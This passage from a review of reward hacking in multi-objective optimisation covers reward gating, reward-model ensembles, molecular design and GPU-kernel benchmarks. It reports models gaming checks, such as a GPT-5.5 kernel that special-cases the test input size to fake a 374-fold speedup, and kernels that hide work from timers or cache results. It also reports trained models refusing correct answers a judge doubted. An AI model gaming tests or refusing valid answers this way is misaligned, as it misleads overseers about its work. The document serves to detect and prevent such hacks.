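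With the brevity reward, gating shortened the larger model's answers by 44%, to an average of 175 tokens, and slightly lowered pass@4. The share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 12% to 33%. But wrong answers also became shorter. About 37% of all answers were short and wrong, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. The gate doesn't reward these answers, but a model that learns to write less also writes less on problems it can't solve.

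Gating barely changed pass@4 when the same model wrote programs (0.595, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone), and the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. Gating also worked on maths with all three rewards (correctness, brevity and negative answers), where accuracy per attempt was 0.452, compared with 0.503 for correctness alone and 0.018 for the plain sum.

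The gate weight λ needs little tuning. Li and colleagues varied it from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model with the brevity reward, and accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282. Gating reduced accuracy more on the two Llama models, from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627 with a brevity reward. The adapted constraint did about as well as gating on those two models.

Nobody outside the group appears to have tested this exact formula, but Liu and colleagues had already described a similar rule, which counts an easier reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold. They credit the idea to earlier work. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and count equally, their rule ranks answers in the same order as gating with λ = 1. They report that the rule improved the more important objective more than giving it a larger weight did, and that changing the weights had closer to the intended effect once the rule was in place.

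### Choosing which reward to trust

A developer who gates one reward on another has to know which should come first. The order is usually obvious for correctness and brevity. For less obvious cases, Li and colleagues propose a short trial run on each reward alone, starting from the same model each time. They then measure how far each run moved the model and trust the reward that moved it least. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will pull the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as nine-token answers.

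They measure the drift on answers from the model after its trial run:

drift = average of log(π_T(y) / π₀(y)) ÷ average length of an answer in tokens.

Here π_T(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y after the trial, and π₀(y) is the probability before it. Answers from the original model are a poor test of drift because they would hardly ever include the new shortcut. When Li and colleagues used such answers to measure drift on Qwen3-4B, the brevity reward appeared to move the model less than the correctness reward did (0.15 against 0.68).

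The drift measured on the new answers was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. The method picked correctness in all eight combinations of model and task in the main experiments, where the auxiliary reward caused between 2.8 and 23 times as much drift as correctness did. Each trial lasted 300 steps with smaller batches, so it needed about 7.5% as many answers as a full run.

Low drift means that the model can earn a reward without changing much. The reward may still be wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for answering in English would cause almost no drift in a model that already does so, and the method would favour it. A shortcut can also cause little drift if the model often used it before training. In the simplified model, the drift after a completed trial is −log of how often the model behaved that way before. If it had guessed 30% of the time and tried to solve the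 problem 5% of the time, the drift would be 1.2 for the brevity reward and 3.0 for the correctness reward, so the method would favour brevity.

Gating also requires one reward that deserves priority. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when there are several primary rewards, or none. If the chosen reward is easy to hack, gating makes the damage worse by giving that reward control over all the others.

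### Separate targets for each prompt

Image generation often has no primary reward, only several rough proxies. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the highest reward an image can earn without reward hacking differs between prompts. A single target for all prompts can exceed that limit for some of them, and the model can then score higher only by taking shortcuts.

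One method generates 50 images for each prompt before training and uses the Pareto front of those images as that prompt's target. Optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement, matches the scores of new images to points on the front. During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of hacking. If it finds any, the program removes the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the model.

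One image-generation study started with four rewards and ended with the two that best predicted human preferences. On a standard set of prompts, 17.1% of the new model's images beat the original model's on all four rewards, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative. Human judges preferred the new model's images to those from a weighted sum about 80% of the time. The weighted sum used all four rewards, so dropping the two weaker predictors may explain part of this result.

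Ba and colleagues designed the method for images. When Li and colleagues adapted it to maths with a brevity reward, Qwen3-4B scored 0.203 on pass@4. Because the task was so different, this is weak evidence against the original method, but it shows why a Pareto front is a poor target when one reward matters most. If no answer in the group is both correct and short, a short wrong answer is on the front with the long correct ones and gets the same score.

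The table matches each repair to the situation that suits it best, based on these experiments.

| Situation | Repair | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards use different scales, and a good answer can easily earn all of them | Normalise each reward separately | How often good answers earn every reward |
| An auxiliary property only has to reach a known level | Constraint | Whether good answers can meet the level, and whether the model collapses before the weight falls |
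| Every reward is sound, but the model learns some much faster than others | Adaptive weights | Whether a lagging reward deserves more weight |
| One reward is reliable and matters most | Gating | Whether useless answers can earn the primary reward |
| No reward has priority, and the best possible scores differ between prompts | Separate targets for each prompt | Whether the images behind each target are good ones |

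## Checking for hacks that satisfy every objective

When a hack scores well on every objective, someone has to find it without relying on the scores. Such hacks can occur with simple formulas, learned scorers, and tests that a program has to pass.

### Two scores from one spectrum

Pratiush and colleagues relied on the lattice reward to expose a blurred, high-contrast image of gold, but both of their scores come from the image's power spectrum. This lists the power |F(k)|² of each striped pattern k in the Fourier transform F. Parseval's theorem links the variation in an image's brightness to its total power, so the two rewards are

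- contrast = √(sum of |F(k)|² over all k outside the centre) / F(0)
- lattice reward = mean of log(1 + |F(k)|) over all k outside the centre

Here F(0), the value at the centre, is the sum of all the pixel values. The 1 inside the logarithm makes an absent pattern contribute zero.

Pratiush and colleagues don't compare their rewards in this way, but their formulas show that noise can score higher than a perfect lattice. Suppose an image has 100 patterns outside the centre, with a total power of 10,000, and F(0) is 200. The contrast is 100/200 = 0.50 however the power is distributed, but the lattice reward depends heavily on the distribution.

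| Distribution of the power | Contrast | Lattice reward |
|---|---|---|
| All in four sharp lattice peaks | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 99% in the four peaks, 1% spread over the other 96 patterns | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Spread evenly over all 100 patterns | 0.50 | 2.40 |

Four equal peaks each have |F| = 50, so the reward is 4 × log(51) / 100 = 0.16. With an even spread, every pattern has |F| = 10, and the reward is log(11) = 2.40. The logarithm rises steeply for weak patterns and slowly for strong ones, so moving power from a strong pattern to a weak one raises the average, and no other distribution scores higher than the even spread.

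Random noise spreads its power roughly evenly across spatial frequencies, so at equal contrast an image of pure noise dominates an image of a perfect lattice. The lattice reward guards against blur because blurring removes fine patterns without replacing them, but it rewards fine patterns whether they come from the sample or from noise.

A search that controls only the lenses may never find such an image. Changing the lenses changes the shape of the beam, which multiplies the strength of each pattern in the sample by a factor between 0 and 1. The lenses can weaken a pattern or restore it, but can't create one that the sample lacks. Most of the noise comes from the random arrival of electrons and depends on the dose. At a fixed dose, it is about the same for every lens setting, so differences in the lattice reward come mainly from the sample.

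A search that also sets the exposure could find a much worse hack. If a pixel receives n electrons on average, the random variation is about √n, so noise alone gives a contrast of 1/√n. At about 3.6 electrons per pixel this is 0.525, the highest contrast that Pratiush and colleagues report on gold. Shorter exposures would also lower F and therefore the lattice reward, unless the software rescales every image to the same brightness or the search can turn up the detector's gain. In those cases both scores would rise as noise obscured the image.

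The simulations show a hint of this problem even at a fixed dose. The lens setting with the highest lattice reward gave an image that Pratiush and colleagues describe as noisy and full of artefacts. The image had low contrast, so the contrast reward still penalised it. They warn that maximising contrast alone might emphasise noise, and maximising the lattice reward alone might favour periodic artefacts. Combining the two rewards protects against faults that raise one score and lower the other, but noise can raise both.

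A third score calculated from the power spectrum might penalise noise, but the spectrum shows only how strong each pattern of stripes is, not where the stripes lie. Shifting every pattern sideways by a random distance would turn the gold particles into a meaningless texture without changing any score based on the spectrum. Rewarding agreement between two scans, already a remedy for stripes from interference, would also penalise random noise.

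### Scorers that make the same mistakes

When reward models are learned, nobody can find a shared blind spot by comparing formulas. Developers often train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores they combine, in the hope that the models make different mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to score answers. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged when a search selected for high scores. Given 16 answers to score, two reward models with different pretraining gave their top scores to different answers more than half the time.

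Combining five reward models helped, especially when each had its own pretraining. In one test, a program generated several summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the original model's 85.3% of the time when one reward model supplied the scores, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

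The ensembles did not stop five hacks that every member rewarded. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid errors.

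Combining the scores cautiously does not protect against these hacks. Taking the lowest of the five scores penalises an answer that any one model scores low, but if all five overrate lists, the lowest score is also too high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models' scores differ usefully on borderline answers, but that the models extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data, where optimisation tends to lead.

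Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error shared by every judge. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Raising the quality by any amount and lowering every error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. If three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9, it may be a good answer, or all three may have overrated it by 5. Their disagreement is the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires a measure from outside the group or a further assumption about the errors.

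The same work gives a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In tests on real reward models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent judges.

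A longer search can quickly cancel this protection. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest error among K answers grows roughly as √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the group's average error. Four judges equivalent to 1.5 independent judges reduce v by a third compared with one judge. Searching 181 answers (32^1.5) with these four judges would then find an error about as large as searching 32 answers with one judge.

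Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining five judges. For each of 120 maths problems, the judges chose among 32 answers from a very small language model. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The plain average of the judges chose a correct one for 10% of the problems, and the best single judge for 7.5%. No rule did reliably better than the plain average. On average, a single judge scored 2.8 percentage points below the full group, so adding judges helped slightly. These results come from one task and a model that rarely solved the problems, so they may not apply to stronger models.

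*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a proxy loses little true reward if the proxy is close to the true reward on the original model's answers. It also calculates how quickly averaging an ensemble of proxies closes the gap. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between the proxies.

Errors shared by several judges also persist through full training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged a model's solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the group's reward kept rising, just as it had with a single judge. The trained model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges accepted. Judges can also share an unjustified doubt. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), trained models refused to give correct answers they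 could produce, because the judge had treated answers of that kind as doubtful. The refusals persisted with a jury of judges.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained several specialised parts within one reward model and then merged them, to try to get the benefit of an ensemble with less compute. With an ordinary reward model, the score used in training rose, while the score from a larger reference model rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the reference score reached a higher peak and fell less afterwards. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary reward model agreed with human preferences about helpfulness on only 44.6% of pairs, worse than guessing. The reference model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it may have missed errors that they all shared.

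### Molecules unlike anything in the data

Automated drug design has many objectives and often uses a learned model to predict each one. Each model is reliable only for molecules similar to its training data. A search can therefore satisfy every objective by finding a molecule so unusual that none of the predictions is reliable.

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a system called DyRAMO to prevent reward hacking. They wanted molecules that block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The molecules also had to resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate model predicted each of the three properties.

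DyRAMO measures reliability by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. For each property i, let sᵢ be the similarity between the new molecule and the closest molecule in that model's training data. The reward is

- (v₁^w₁ × … × vₙ^wₙ)^(1/(w₁ + … + wₙ)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every property
- 0 otherwise

Here vᵢ is how desirable the predicted property is, wᵢ is its weight, and ρᵢ is the minimum similarity. A molecule with excellent predictions for all three properties therefore gets zero reward if its similarity is below the minimum for even one of the models.

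Setting the minimums is difficult. If they are too high, no molecule may satisfy all of them, and if they are too low, the predictions may be worthless. DyRAMO searches for good values by repeating three steps:

1. Choose a minimum similarity for each property.
2. Run a molecule generator that tries to maximise the reward under those minimums.
3. Score the run by multiplying the average reward of its best 10% of molecules by a combined score for how strict the minimums were.

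Three properties with 80 possible minimums each give 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tried 10 at random and used Bayesian optimisation to choose another 30. The score for a run reached about 0.38, while a random search stayed between 0 and 0.2. The chosen minimums were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for resisting breakdown and 0.43 for passing through membranes.

When Yoshizawa and colleagues left out the similarity requirement, the generator still produced molecules with good predictions for all three properties, but these molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs or the training data. The reward was a product of the property scores, which favours balance, but this gave no protection because the unreliable predictions were all high together.

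However, nobody made these molecules and tested them. Yoshizawa and colleagues identified the hacking mainly by how unfamiliar the molecules were, which is also what DyRAMO restricts. The comparison shows that the requirement keeps the search among familiar molecules, but not how many of the unfamiliar ones would have failed.

A test with known drugs is stronger evidence. Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the property models' training data, and DyRAMO still produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that linked the three sets of training data, and DyRAMO rediscovered some that laboratory experiments had shown to block EGFR strongly. The generator had learned from 224,153 molecules in a public database, which may have included these drugs, so the tests don't show that it could design them without having seen them in training.

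Similarity can also be a poor guide to reliability. At an *activity cliff*, a small change in structure causes a large change in effect, so a molecule can be very similar to the training data and still get a badly wrong prediction. DyRAMO became less strict as objectives were added. With 13 properties, it set most of its similarity minimums low, because few molecules are similar to the training data of all 13 models.

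Physics-based calculations can also be exploited. Docking, a common one, estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 perspective on drug design, describes generators that attach long, flexible chains to a molecule. The chains touch more of the protein and raise the docking score, but they make the drug harder to produce and less able to enter cells. The paper recommends checking the results with an independent method, such as simulating how the molecule and protein move. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) uses such a simulation to test whether a molecule stays in place after docking.

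Failures are harder to trace in more complex systems. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of language models that design molecules in many steps, notes that a poor result may come from the reward, the plan, the choice of tool or even a conversion between file formats. It recommends recording how each molecule was produced and testing how the system responds to unreliable feedback, as well as checking the final scores.

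### Programs that only look fast

Language models can also write and rewrite code to raise a measured score. A common task is to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. The two objectives are correct output, which a test checks, and speed, which a timer measures.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that met both the correctness and speed objectives without doing the required computation. The task was to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The test used only positive numbers, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, and computed ReLU properly for any other size. The kernel passed the test with a measured speed 374 times that of PyTorch,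 the standard software.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on 247 such problems, taking the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts. They made the correctness test harder by repeating it with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposed the ReLU shortcut and caught more failures than the other changes. Multiplying by 3 and by 0.01 revealed ordinary numerical errors that the original test had missed.

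They also made the speed comparison fairer by turning on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which users can do with one line of code. Together with the tougher tests, this change reduced GPT-5.5's average speed from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison. The tougher tests mattered more for the simplest problems, where they alone reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

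Zhang and colleagues added memory use as a third metric. It exposed a trade-off, since 28% of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5 used more memory than PyTorch. But it would not have caught the ReLU shortcut, because a kernel that returns its input doesn't need memory for a separate output and so would have scored well on memory too. Testing correctness on more varied inputs helped against this shortcut.

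Some hacks passed even the tougher tests. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that four were hacks and two were legitimate. The language models had also written some of the kernels, so they may have shared blind spots with the models they were judging.

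Varying the inputs also doesn't help when the problem itself is badly chosen. Zhang and colleagues excluded three of the original 250 tasks because the correct output was zero for every input. A program that just returned zeros would have been correct and could have appeared 30 to 200 times faster than PyTorch.

Other systems exploited the timer instead of the correctness test. *CUDA-L1* (2025), on training a model to write faster kernels by reinforcement learning, describes programs that moved work onto parallel streams that the timer didn't measure. Others stored earlier results and returned them when the same memory address appeared again. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that optimise kernels, including programs that delayed the calculation until the correctness check, which ran after the timer had stopped. The remedies included making fresh copies of the inputs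 and having a language model inspect the code.

Programs can also genuinely pass both tests while avoiding the task. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including calling the existing PyTorch operation and running a new kernel but ignoring its result. To check for these hacks, the developers used a language model as a judge and automatically analysed which code each program could reach.

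Training can make such a shortcut spread quickly. In *Kevin* (2025), a small model that couldn't write correct kernels often copied the PyTorch version instead. These copies were probably the only attempts that received a reward, and normalising the advantages strongly reinforced them, much as it does with short wrong answers in maths training. Switching to a more capable model reduced the problem, but that model still improved only the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. A stricter rule then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions.

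### A checking procedure

Before a search begins, the laboratory or developer can limit what the search may change. On a microscope, they can fix the exposure, the detector gain and the image processing, unless the search needs to change them. A program that writes code shouldn't have access to the timer or the test inputs. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs and their sizes from the instructions and generated new kernels, none of the four surviving hacks still worked. These limits don't stop hacks that use a setting the search has to control, such as the focus. They can also rule out good solutions. For example, a fragile sample may need a shorter exposure than the fixed one.

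It also helps to check the results with a measure that the search never receives. For gold, this could be the spacing between rows of atoms, compared with the known value. The measure should draw on different information than the rewards do. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their trained models with a larger reward model that had learned from the same human preferences. Judging them with a different language model, which had not seen that data, revealed more hacking.

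Finding a trustworthy measure is hard when the goal is vague. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families, whose rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one was a poor guide to the open-ended answers. An outside measure also misses anything it doesn't record. For example, correct spacing between atoms doesn't prove that the beam left the rest of the sample intact.

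The measure also becomes less useful each time someone uses it to choose between runs. If a laboratory makes 20 equally good runs and keeps the one with the best outside score, random error alone will put that score, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

During the search, an alarm can compare each score's average over the last ten measurements with its average over the previous ten. It should go off when one score levels off near its maximum while another falls. Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained with fixed, equal weights. The alarm will sometimes go off during a harmless move along the front, and it will miss the noisy microscope image because neither score falls.

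An alarm for impossible scores can catch some of those cases, but it misses hacks that produce a believable improvement. The ReLU kernel's input held about 1.6 billion numbers, so reading them and writing the result means moving about 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU's memory can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that does the full computation needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. For such a kernel to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second, which is easy to check.

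The search also needs a stopping rule written down in advance. A reasonable rule is to cap the number of measurements, check the outside measure at intervals, and stop early if three checks in a row show no improvement. The laboratory then goes back to the setting with the best outside score. A plateau in hypervolume can't replace the outside measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, where accuracy rose before it fell, such a rule would probably have kept most of the gain. The rule doesn't help if the search finds the hack at the start, and it may end the search too early if quality would have dipped and then recovered.

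After the search, the laboratory should measure the best few settings again. Two scans of the same area have a correlation of

(variance from the sample) / (variance from the sample + variance from noise),

provided the sample hasn't moved. An image with a contrast of 0.525 and an average of 100 electrons per pixel would have a correlation of about 0.96. An image of pure noise with the same contrast would have a correlation near zero. Repeats also expose settings that won by luck. They don't expose a hack that works every time, since a defocused image is just as blurred in the second scan. The ReLU kernel would have passed any number of repeats with positive inputs, so for programs the repeats should use new kinds of input.

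A person should then inspect solutions along the front, including its ends. Inspection won't reveal that a molecule is toxic, and it can miss a good solution that is no longer on the front. In the example with 100 patterns, the noisy image dominates the perfect lattice, so someone who looked only at the front would never see the lattice. Looking at a random handful of discarded solutions takes little effort. If an expert prefers one of them to the solution that dominates it, the scores omit something that matters.
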